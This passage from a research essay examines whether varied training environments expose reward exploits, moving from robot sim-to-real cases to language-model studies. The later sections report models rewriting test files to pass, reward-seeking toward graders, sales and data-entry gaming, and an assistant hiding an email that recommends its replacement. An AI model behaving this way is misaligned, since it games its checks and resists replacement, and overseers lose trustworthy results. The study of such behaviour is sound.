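The stiff-legged walk is slower than the ordinary walk and transfers worse, so evolution can discard it. The other three form a Pareto front, meaning that none beats another on both speed and transfer, and the designer has to choose among them. Combining the two columns into a single score would require the team to decide beforehand how much speed to give up for a given improvement in transfer.

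The second objective measures how closely behaviour on the robot matches behaviour in the simulator, not whether that behaviour is legitimate. A full-size boat circling for points, as in CoastRunners, might behave just as it did in simulation and get an excellent transferability score. A gait that looks different on the robot but still does the job would score poorly, although Jakobi would count it as a successful transfer. The scores are also predicted from a handful of tested behaviours, so they may be wrong for an exploit that resembles none of them.

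### Ordinary causes of failure

Aljalbout and colleagues list the differences between simulators and real robots and the symptoms each difference tends to produce. Four groups of these differences account for many of the failures that a tester could mistake for an exploit that has stopped working.

| Cause | What simulators often leave out | Possible result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time to process readings and send commands, and lost messages | Late corrections, freezing or jerky movement |
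| Motors | Slack in the gears, falling battery voltage, hidden filters in the manufacturer's software | Weak or unstable movement |
| Sensing | Drift, distortion, and noise that changes with motion or lighting | Wrong responses to unfamiliar readings |
| Contact | Materials that deform, and friction that varies with speed | Slipping, or a dropped object |

Several of these can occur together. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance, names touch sensing, motors and contact as the main obstacles for a five-fingered robot hand. There are no torque sensors at the joints, so the researchers had to measure how motor current relates to torque before a policy could control the hand's grip. Robots also change with use. Lupu and colleagues found that walking wore holes in their robot's feet and covered the floor with fine dust, which altered the friction.

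A legitimate gait that fails because of a delay can look just like an exploit that fails because its loophole is missing, since the robot falls over in both cases. A sound strategy with very little margin for error may also fail. Even when the strategy is an exploit, it may fail on the robot for another reason. The fish's real motor is much weaker than the one in the training simulator and responds about 14 milliseconds late. If the researchers had tried the flutter in water and the fish had stayed put, the motor might have been unable to produce the flutter. They would have had to measure the tail's motion to find out. The likely cause would have been the fluid model if the tail had fluttered as intended, or the motor if the tail had barely moved.

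Large differences can also be harmless. The policy that did run on the fish had trained with the same unrealistic motor, and by mistake it beat the tail 1.5 times as fast as intended. It still came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 stationary targets.

To find the cause of a failure, a team can measure these differences on the robot and add them to the simulator one at a time. Suppose the invented walker's ordinary gait makes the robot fall, and also makes the simulated walker fall after the team adds the robot's measured delay of 20 milliseconds. The delay is then enough to explain the failure. If the stamping gait still skids at 4 metres a second in the simulator with realistic delay, motors and sensor noise, those differences don't explain why it fails on the real floor, and the contact code is the next thing to test.

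## Legitimate strategies that fail the test

A good gait can fail on a real robot because a carelessly built simulator didn't account for delays or weak motors. But a good strategy can also fail when the simulator is nearly perfect. In one example from control theory, an error of just over 1% in one number makes the best possible controller for a task fail.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

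The control theorist John Doyle published the example in 1978. It concerns linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard way to steer a system using noisy measurements. The system has two changing quantities, or states, x₁ and x₂:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

A dot means a rate of change, u is the controller's command, and y is the only measurement. Random noise w disturbs both states with intensity σ, and random noise v blurs the measurement with intensity 1. Without control, small errors in the states keep growing, like the tilt of a pole balanced on its end. The controller has to keep x₁ + x₂ near zero without using large commands, so it minimizes the long-run average of

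q(x₁ + x₂)² + u²

where a larger q makes errors in the states more costly.

The best controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the states, and it corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. A feedback rule then turns the estimates, x̂₁ and x̂₂, into a command:

u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂)

The optimal multipliers are f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

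Doyle then replaced u with mu in the equation for ẋ₂. The gain m is the actual strength of the motor divided by the strength the controller assumes, so m = 1 means that the model is right. The roots of a fourth-degree polynomial determine whether errors grow or die out. They can die out only if all of its coefficients are positive, and two of the coefficients depend on m. These two give the conditions

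d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. A motor more than 1% stronger than expected therefore makes the system unstable. Positive coefficients don't guarantee stability, but a full check of the polynomial only raises the lower limit to about 0.93. If d and f are both 100, a motor just over 0.01% too strong makes the system unstable.

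If a tester ran the controller with d = f = 10 in many copies of the simulator, with motor strengths spread evenly from 5% too weak to 5% too strong, the controller would fail in about 40% of them. Yet it exploits nothing, because it does what the designer asked and relies only on features that the real system has. In Jakobi's terms, it is base set exclusive but not base set robust.

Someone defending the test can reply that tolerating only small changes in a real feature is different from depending on an unreal one, such as the contact error that the invented walker's stamping needs. The reply is right that Doyle's controller is not an exploit, because the controller works as long as the motor strength is right. But it also means that a single failure is no longer enough to show that a strategy is an exploit.

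The example also doesn't show that most optimal controllers are this fragile. The same noise drives both states, which is unusual, and the controller has to estimate them from one measurement. If it could measure both states directly, the same feedback rule with f = 10 would be stable at any gain above 0.2. Doyle suggested adding some margin by designing the filter for fictitious noise. With q = 1, assuming enormous noise in x₂ alone produces a controller that tolerates gains from about half to more than 100 times the expected value. That controller is no longer optimal for the original noise, and optimizing only for the original conditions doesn't reward giving up performance for this margin.

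### Walkers that recover only from small disturbances

Passive-dynamic walkers are machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors, swinging their legs like pendulums. Their gait is legitimate by almost any standard, but small disturbances can end it.

Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005), in *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, studied the simplest model of such a walker, two stiff legs joined by a hinge at the hip. They set it on a slope that drops 4 millimetres per metre and calculated which combinations of leg angle and speed at the start of a step led to steady walking. These combinations, called the gait's basin of attraction, covered only 0.3% of the area that ideal control of the swinging leg could have achieved. From most other starting conditions, the walker fell forward or backward.

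The researchers then added a spring and damper at the hip, which moved the swinging leg quickly to its usual forward angle and held it there. A stiff enough spring made the basin almost as large as swing-leg control could make it and barely changed the steady gait. They tried the idea on Mike, a 7-kilogram robot with air-powered muscles. Higher air pressure made Mike's hip stiffer and let it walk off a higher step without falling.

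A test that perturbed the unpowered walker would have rejected a gait that needed only a better way to recover. Retraining avoids this mistake if it can change how the walker recovers, because the same gait can then withstand larger perturbations.

Real walkers can be even harder to judge. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes a Cornell University robot with small motors added to a passive design so that it could walk on level ground. Even at its best tuning, it walked on only about 30% of attempts, and most failures happened because it was launched at slightly the wrong angle or speed. It also fell on uneven ground, and only one of the foot designs the team tried worked. But many of its walks lasted ten or more steps and ended only when it reached a wall or the edge of its table.

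This robot fell on most attempts even on its usual floor, so a single fall on a new floor would have meant very little. A tester would have had to compare success rates over many launches on both floors.

A robot from MIT with such a gait walked down a ramp with its ankle motors holding still, but ran out of energy on a level floor. This looks like a failed frozen-policy test, although the gait on the ramp exploited nothing. Collins and colleagues report that retraining, using a learning algorithm running on the robot, stabilized the desired gait on level ground within minutes. The robot kept learning as it walked, and in one trial it adapted as it went down a hallway, over tiles and outdoors.

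### Gaits tuned to one floor

Researchers can also evolve a gait entirely on a real robot, which rules out simulator errors as an explanation for its success. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, 2005) describes a system that did this on two four-legged Sony robots. Each robot tried gaits and scored them with its own sensors. The fastest early gait covered more than 10 metres, or over forty body lengths, per minute. Hornby calls the early gaits somewhat sensitive to the robot and surroundings in which they evolved.

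Later runs evolved gaits that were meant to be robust, and Sony used one evolved gait in the first consumer version of its robot dog, AIBO. Teams in RoboCup, a robot football competition, face a similar problem because the competition carpet may differ from the one in their laboratory. They benefit from a tuning method simple enough to use at the venue.

In *Evolving Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots*, Valsalam and Miikkulainen report that a real robot using a trot evolved in simulation walked smoothly in a straight line on both linoleum and carpet. This is one demonstration on a different robot, so it doesn't show that simulators produce sturdier gaits. But together the two projects suggest that failure on a new carpet is weak evidence about whether a gait exploits a simulator.

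Retraining helps here too. If a gait tuned to linoleum slips on carpet, a little more training on carpet should restore a similar gait. A team that needs one unchanging gait for every home still has reason to reject the linoleum gait, but for its lack of robustness.

### Racing drones

Drone racing leaves little room for error, because a fast drone flies close to the limits of its motors and a small deviation can make it miss a gate. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift navigated using only its onboard camera and motion sensors.

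The researchers first trained Swift's policy in a simulator. They then flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds in total, while an external camera system tracked its true position. They used these flights to measure how Swift's own position estimates drifted and how the drone's acceleration differed from the simulated values. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further.

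To see how much these corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other controllers in simulation. One was a policy trained in an idealized simulator, another was trained with domain randomization, and the third followed a flight path calculated to be the fastest possible. All three completed the track under ideal conditions. With more accurate aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimates, none completed a single lap. Swift finished in every setting, with slightly slower laps.

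The controller that followed the calculated path is the clearest counterexample to the claim that legitimate strategies survive the test. It failed even though it had no reward to exploit and was only following a plan to fly through the gates as fast as possible. The policy trained with randomization also failed, so training on variation did not guarantee survival.

Keeping changes within the measured uncertainty, a common defence of the test, doesn't help here because the errors in the position estimates came from real flights and the aerodynamic model was fitted to flight data. Retraining does help. Swift was retrained, and Kaufmann and colleagues accept that comparing it with controllers that had no real-world data was not entirely fair. When they gave the other controllers the same model of the position errors, more of their attempts succeeded, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

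Swift could still fail a reasonable-looking test. Its vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make the drone fail. Human pilots cope with such changes much better. A lighting test would help the team learn where Swift can race, but failing it would not make Swift's victories exploits.

### One policy, two drones

A more recent experiment shows how much the size of the change matters. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to race two drones, a 3-inch and a 5-inch. The 3-inch has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the 5-inch, and its motors spin about 50% faster. For each drone, they trained one policy with the drone's measured settings and three more with those settings varied by up to 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to cover both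 drones.

In simulation, every specialized policy crashed in at most 2% of flights on its own drone and at least 99.8% on the other. A team that needs a policy for one drone has no reason to demand that it fly the other. The test would not fail these policies if its changes stayed within measured uncertainty, since nobody who had measured the 3-inch drone would mistake it for the 5-inch one.

The flights on the real 3-inch drone are a harder case. Each policy made three 12-second flights, and the researchers repeated each one in simulation from the same starting conditions. The reward was mainly for progress towards the next gate.

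| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed by the real drone | Average reward on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 | 8.1 |
| Up to 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 | 59.7 |
| Up to 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 | 55.6 |
| Up to 30% | 41 | 37 | 53.6 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 49.3 |

The policy trained without variation failed on the drone whose measurements it had trained on, though Ferede and colleagues report no exploit in it. The same thing happened with the 5-inch drone. The likely explanation is a small margin for error, because training with variations of just 10% restored most of the performance. Retraining therefore resolves this case too, but keeping changes within measured uncertainty does not, because the real drone is the one the policy had to fly.

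The rest of the table shows that the average reward falls with each increase in variation. The general policy gets about 17% less reward than the policy trained with 10% variation. Ferede and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and speed.

### When the rules of a game change

Games change in a different way, because their developers alter the rules. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five players. The system learned over ten months, mainly by playing against itself. During that time the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions with new items and abilities and a changed map. The system had to adapt to them because human players used the latest version.

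New rules can make real skill less useful. If a new version removes an item, a strategy built around that item may stop working even though it was never an exploit. But Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five's old policy usually played well enough after an upgrade to adapt smoothly. They switched to version 7.21d only eight days before the match against the champions, and the system won 2–0. These upgrades are therefore better evidence for the survival claim than against it.

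A change the researchers made themselves caused more trouble. They tried letting the policy, instead of a fixed script, decide when to use Buyback, which lets a player spend gold to revive a dead character at once. At first the policy made worse decisions than the script. Because it was playing against copies of itself, its allies and enemies also misused Buyback, and it began to adapt its whole strategy to these bad games. Its overall skill fell significantly.

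The researchers solved this by introducing changes gradually. They slowly raised the share of training games that used a new feature from none to all. If the system's skill fell along the way, they went back and tried again more slowly. They thought the system would probably have recovered from the sudden change eventually, but perhaps only after repeating a large amount of training.

Retraining therefore resolves the Buyback case only if testers give it enough time. If they stop soon after a sudden change, they might conclude that a sound strategy depended on the old rules. The performance of a continually retrained policy can also understate what good play can achieve under the new rules. After the match, the researchers trained a new system from scratch on the final version of the game, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

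### Variation too wide for the best strategy

Testers sometimes widen the perturbation family (the set of changed environments) to make a test stricter. But if the family includes conditions the robot will never meet, training can favour a cautious strategy over a better one.

Suppose the invented walker's ordinary gait carries it at 1.5 metres a second when the floor's friction coefficient is above 0.55, but the walker falls at once when the coefficient is lower. With a slow shuffle, it moves at 0.7 metres a second on any floor. The team measures the floors where the robot will work and finds coefficients between 0.6 and 0.8.

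| Friction in training | Share of versions where the ordinary gait falls | Average speed of the ordinary gait | Average speed of the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0% | 1.5 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0 to 1 | 55% | 0.675 m/s | 0.7 m/s |

Training on the wider range favours the shuffle, although the ordinary gait is more than twice as fast on every floor the robot will encounter. A policy would have to use one gait unless it could sense the friction, in which case it might use both. The ordinary gait would also fail a frozen-policy test in more than half of the wider range.

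Xie and colleagues measured a similar drawback in simulation, using walking policies for the Laikago robot that weren't given the body's velocity. Randomization raised the longest delay the policies tolerated from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But it lowered the extra weight they could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was one of the randomized settings, and the sideways push they could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. These figures are averages over only three policies in each group. The real robot's delays were short, so it didn't need the added delay tolerance, while the lost tolerance for weight and pushes might have been useful. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only settings where the simulator has significant errors that affect performance.

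This is the strongest argument for keeping changes within measured uncertainty. In the invented example, measuring the floors would show that the low-friction versions are irrelevant. But this approach works only for properties somebody has thought to measure.

### Training Apollo without realistic limits

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that efforts to prepare policies for the real world can prevent them from learning. They repeat the warning that too much randomization makes policies conservative, but their main example is about realism that is too strict.

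At the start of training, a policy sends its joints to random positions. A light robot stutters, the stuttering soon becomes rapid steps, and the robot then learns to stand and walk. A heavy humanoid needs stiffer motor control to hold itself up. If a robot's dimensions grow by a factor c, Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that the required stiffness grows as c⁴ but the available torque (turning force) only as c³. A robot twice the size would therefore need 16 times the stiffness but have only 8 times the torque. With realistic settings, the random movements quickly hit the motors' limits and the policy learns slowly. Softer settings make learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly to the real robot.

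The researchers got around this by training in two simulators:

1. They trained a walking policy in an idealized simulator with soft motor control and no joint friction, delay, or limits on torque and speed. Alongside it, they trained a second network to predict the robot's next pose.
2. They trained a new policy in a realistic simulator and rewarded it for matching the predicted poses.
3. They ran the new policy on the real Apollo without further training.

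Morgenstein and colleagues present this as a case study in a position paper and give no walking speeds, fall rates or comparison with ordinary training. The case study shows that the approach can work, but not how much it helps.

The argument shows a weakness in the retraining test. If training in a realistic simulator never produces a certain gait, the gait may be impossible there, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find it. Giving the new policy the old movements to imitate makes the test fairer, because the policy no longer has to discover them by chance.

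The same help would not restore the invented walker's speed. A new policy could learn to copy its rapid stamping, but on a floor without the contact error, the stamping would no longer push the robot forward. Because the new policy had reproduced the movements, the team would know that the learning algorithm had not caused the loss of speed.

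## Exploits that survive varied training environments

Changing the environment stops an exploit only if the change removes something the exploit needs. Designers who vary a simulator usually change its friction, masses, lighting or layout but keep the same scoring rule, so an exploit of that rule can work in every version.

### When the same score applies everywhere

As before, J_ξ(π) is the average reward that policy π earns in the version of the simulator with settings ξ. The reward is a proxy, and every version computes it by the same rule. Suppose an exploit e scores at least as well as any rival policy π in each version:

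J_ξ(e) ≥ J_ξ(π) for every ξ

The difference J_ξ(e) − J_ξ(π) is then never negative, so its average can't be negative either, whatever probabilities the designer gives the versions:

E[J_ξ(e)] ≥ E[J_ξ(π)]

Training for the worst case doesn't help. Let w be the version in which the exploit scores lowest. The rival scores no more than the exploit in w, and the rival's own lowest score can't be above its score in w:

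min J_ξ(e) = J_w(e) ≥ J_w(π) ≥ min J_ξ(π)

Adding more versions of the simulator won't eliminate an exploit that scores at least as well as the intended behavior in all of them. The example below uses invented scores for the boat in CoastRunners, which circled for points instead of racing.

| Version | Circling | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Thin water | 130 | 110 |
| Normal water | 120 | 100 |
| Thick water | 90 | 80 |
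| Average | 113 | 97 |
| Worst | 90 | 80 |

Suppose the designers add a fourth version whose course has no lagoon, where circling scores 0 and racing scores 100. Racing now has the higher average, 97.5 against 85, and the better worst case. The new course helps because circling loses there, so the condition in the proof no longer holds. But a policy could still average 110 by circling wherever it found a lagoon and racing elsewhere, which is similar to detecting a flaw before using it.

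The result concerns which policy scores higher, and training may not find that policy. It also covers ties, where an exploit and a legitimate policy score the same in every version, so training across those versions gives no reason to prefer either.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

NetHack is a dungeon game that draws its maps with text symbols and generates new levels for every game, so an agent can't rely on a memorized route. In one benchmark task, the agent has to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The benchmark counts a success when the Oracle's symbol appears next to the agent on the map.

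In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that reached 40% "success" on this task without going down to the Oracle. On the first level, it ate a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. While a character hallucinates, the game draws monsters with random symbols. The agent stayed near a monster until the game drew it as the Oracle, which the benchmark recorded as a success. Dharna and colleagues include the case in their collection.

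This exploit kept working in new dungeons because they all had the same success check and the same rules for hallucination. The variation did rule out a fixed sequence of moves, the kind of exploit that sticky actions disrupted in the Atari games. The agent instead learned a flexible strategy, as the designers of varied environments hope, but for the wrong goal. In an unfamiliar level, it had to find a mold, survive the fight and then find another monster.

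Hallucinating was probably not the best possible policy even by the flawed score. A skilled player who walked down to the Oracle might well succeed in more than 40% of games. But that route is long and dangerous, and training can select only among the policies it finds. An exploit can therefore survive variation without meeting the strict condition in the proof, as long as it outscores the legitimate policies that training finds.

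Removing every yellow mold from some of the dungeons would have exposed this strategy, as would checking the Oracle's true position in the game's memory. Both changes are obvious once someone has seen the exploit, but a designer who only wanted more variety would have had little reason to try either.

### Four thousand puzzles with one writable checker

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a case in which the proxy and the true reward are both exact. A language model has to combine several numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, but it can also edit a second file that contains the test.

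The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The researchers never used the true reward in training, which is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. They counted an attempt as cheating when the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0.

The models were trained on 4,000 puzzles. An answer memorized for one puzzle generally fails on the others, but rewriting the test to always pass works on every puzzle. No honest policy can score higher, so the condition in the proof holds exactly.

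Even so, only two of the eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of its attempts, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six models got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then trained the six honest models to imitate examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, before applying reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but the cheats passed too and made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples. After imitating these examples and going through further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its attempts, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

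In both experiments, the 4,000 puzzles were equally varied and cheating earned a higher score, but the models differed in how likely they were to try it. A low rate of cheating after varied training can therefore mean that the model never discovered the exploit, in which case a few bad examples may be enough to make it start cheating.

### Optimizing an exploit over many conditions

Variation can also make an exploit stronger. The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture or object altered, often only slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong label. Many early adversarial examples stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed.

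Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the pattern survive such changes by including them in the search. Let x be the altered object, t a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and y the wrong label they wanted. They looked for

x* = arg max over x of E_t [ log P(y | t(x)) ]

while limiting how different the object could look from the original. P is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The resulting objects fooled classifiers from many angles, even after the researchers had made them with a 3D printer. One was a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

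This is the same objective as domain randomization, except that the search optimizes an object instead of a policy and maximizes the classifier's error instead of a reward. Both searches keep what works across most conditions and discard what works in only a few. Athalye and colleagues wanted an exploit and a robot's designers want a good gait, but the search selects only for score. If the highest-scoring behaviour is an exploit, varied training will make it more reliable.

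Suppose the invented walker's stamping works at only one value of friction because each stamp must be timed exactly. Testing the frozen policy with varied friction would catch this exploit. If the team instead trains across a wide range of friction but leaves the contact error in place, training can produce a stamping rhythm that tolerates changes in friction.

The same friction test is then nearly useless. If 95% of legitimate gaits and 90% of exploits pass it, a pass multiplies the odds of legitimacy by less than 1.06, compared with 4 in the first invented example. A team that trains on one set of changes needs to reserve different ones for testing, such as a second contact model.

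### Reward-seeking as a strategy for every task

Language models now train on large collections of tasks, each scored by a grader, which is a program or another model. A model in training could exploit nearly every task by working out what the grader checks for and supplying it, whereas rewriting a test file works only on tasks where that file is writable.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A policy that simply repeats actions that once earned reward doesn't count, because it doesn't represent the grader.

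A reward-seeking model does the intended work and scores as well as a legitimate one when the grader rewards the right thing, and it scores higher when the grader is wrong. So a model that always predicts its grader correctly meets the condition in the proof even when every task has a different flaw, or none. Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking, since training cannot penalize it.

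Ordinary behaviour can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate the grader's preferences from the developer's, researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then got the same task, which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest.

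They did this with versions saved during the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. That training run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents favoured finishing | Broke the promise when documents favoured honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

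The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it read about the grader in the documents. In 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's preferences also rose on average during training, while sensitivity to differences between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed flat or changed much less. If the model had just become more responsive to documents of any kind, its sensitivity should have risen similarly for every party.

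The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the evidence about change over time comes from one training run at one company. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, in which the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. Neither experiment isolates the effect of task variety, because the late version of o3 had received more training than the early one, whether or not its tasks were more varied.

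### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that with the amount of computation held fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why the fixed budget matters. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. In half of them it tries a trick specific to the task, and in the other half it reasons about the grader. Each trick takes 500 attempts to learn and helps on only one task. Reasoning about the grader takes 5,000 attempts to learn, but attempts on any task count toward that total.

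| Number of tasks | Attempts at each specific trick | Attempts at reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500, enough to learn all of them | 5,000, enough to learn it |
| 100 | 50, too few to learn any | 5,000, enough to learn it |

The model learns both ways of scoring well when trained on 10 tasks, but only the general one when trained on 100. This conclusion assumes that practice carries over fully between tasks for the general strategy and not at all for the other.

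*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong that thanks van der Weij for comments, works out a fuller version. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, reward-seeking or not, and its equations resemble those that biologists use for competition between two types in a population. In their classic form,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r − l)

where p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, r is the average reward of those attempts and l is the average reward of the rest. The share grows whenever r is above l. It changes slowly when p is close to 0, so a rare strategy takes a long time to spread.

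The post adds that r and l rise with practice. Each kind of attempt improves only the corresponding skill, and both skills can eventually reach the same maximum. Some of what the model learns in one environment carries over to others, including the habit of reasoning about reward. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts more effective or improves faster. Adding similar environments has the same effect as speeding up learning, and it most helps whatever carries over best.

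In simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of different environments grew, provided that it had an average skill advantage and transferred at least as well as the specific skills. Models initially less inclined to reason about reward needed more environments before reward-seeking became dominant. Unlike the fixed-budget prediction, these simulations assume that training continues until convergence.

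The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at the task itself does nothing to improve reward-seeking attempts. One reader wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn, because reward-seeking may be wasted effort if it depends on the specific skill anyway. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. This objection matters most for the prediction, since varied training should also favour useful general skills. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over them mainly where graders reward something other than good work.

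Researchers have tested some of the mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation from evolutionary biology to follow traits that training doesn't directly reward. For a trait that can be read from the model's answers, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, and s is how much of it one answer shows. ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers are written to please the grader (s = 1) and the rest aren't (s = 0). If one step multiplies the probability of the grader-pleasing answers by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the covariance of ω and s is 0.1, and the share of grader-pleasing answers rises from 50% to 60%.

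Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer. They rewarded only correctness and measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model's answers. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in this influence, which makes it useful for monitoring a trait. But because the equation is true by definition, its accuracy can't show that reward-seeking is the trait that varied training will spread.

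Apollo Research also checked its framework, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, on several models and training set-ups. Testing the prediction about variety requires a more specific experiment, which *Physics of RL* proposes. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward gives a measured advantage, fine-tune a model to do some of this reasoning from the start, and then train copies of it on different numbers of environments. If the theory is right, copies trained on more environments should need less of this initial reasoning for reward-seeking to become dominant.

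### Specification gaming across eight settings

If training on some tasks teaches a general habit, the habit should appear in tasks that look quite different. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for specification gaming in eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link to a rating form from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
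| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant more often than one that recommends a replacement for a different tool |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to meet a quota |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
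| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer after being told that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, actions | Picking a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Average rates across models were highest for easy coding problems, sales, and multiple choice with the score revealed. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

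The researchers also compared four open models with versions that had received further training in reasoning, mostly through reinforcement learning. The trained version gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The relative increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The coding settings most resemble the tasks these models trained on, so much of the effect may be limited to similar tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that gaming in the other settings may rise more once developers train on a wider range of tasks, which the theory about variety also predicts.

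The increases don't establish that the models used one general strategy. Before the extra training, some models had trouble making any progress in the data-entry task, so they could not have gamed it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the trained models had learned exploits or only a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

When the prompt told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't complete, the rate fell sharply, to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. An instruction not to record invalid sales brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero. Both instructions worked less well in the coding settings.

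### Varying the scoring as well as the world

A defender of the environment test can reply that the designers in these cases varied the wrong thing, and that they should vary the score if the flaw is there.

This can work in training if the scoring rules have different flaws and the policy can't tell which rule applies. Let V(π) be the value of a policy's behaviour to the designer, and let b_k(π) be the error that scoring rule k makes about it. If training draws a rule at random for each attempt, the policy is trained on

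E_k[V(π) + b_k(π)] = V(π) + E_k[b_k(π)]

When several scoring rules are used together, errors in different directions cancel, leaving a score close to the value the designer cares about, but an error that all the rules share remains in full. For example, if one checker for a summary overrates length, another overrates brevity, and both overrate a confident tone, using them together removes the incentive to pad or cut the summary but not the incentive to sound confident.

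If the policy can detect which rule is in use, it can switch between exploits, writing a long summary for one checker and a short one for the other. Højmark and colleagues warn of a similar problem with training against misbehaviour, which may only change the model's predictions of what graders reward in particular settings.

In a frozen-policy test, by contrast, the policy must be able to recognize the rule, because the tester is checking whether its behaviour changes when the rule does. The customer-service and email settings use a simple form of this comparison. An assistant that hides only the email recommending its own replacement is responding to the threat to its standing.

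Such a test needs a case where the score conflicts with what the designer wants, so somebody has to know what the right behaviour is. In *Countdown-Code*, arithmetic determines the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to specify that the company's leaders wanted honesty and that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

The model must also accept the information about the grader without treating it as a test. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, models noticed the conflict between users and grader and chose what they thought the evaluators hoped to see. One of them, GPT-5.5, took the conflict for a test and submitted code in the style that users preferred. Partly for this reason, the researchers trained the models further on documents containing the information instead of putting it in the prompt, so a tester must be able to fine-tune the model.

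The documents can have side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because both discussed honesty at length. Only the difference between the two copies is therefore very informative about the grader's influence.

A model could also respond to something other than the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a wider family of motivations plausible. For example, a model that cared about being chosen for release might ignore a change of grader that didn't affect its release, and so pass the test.

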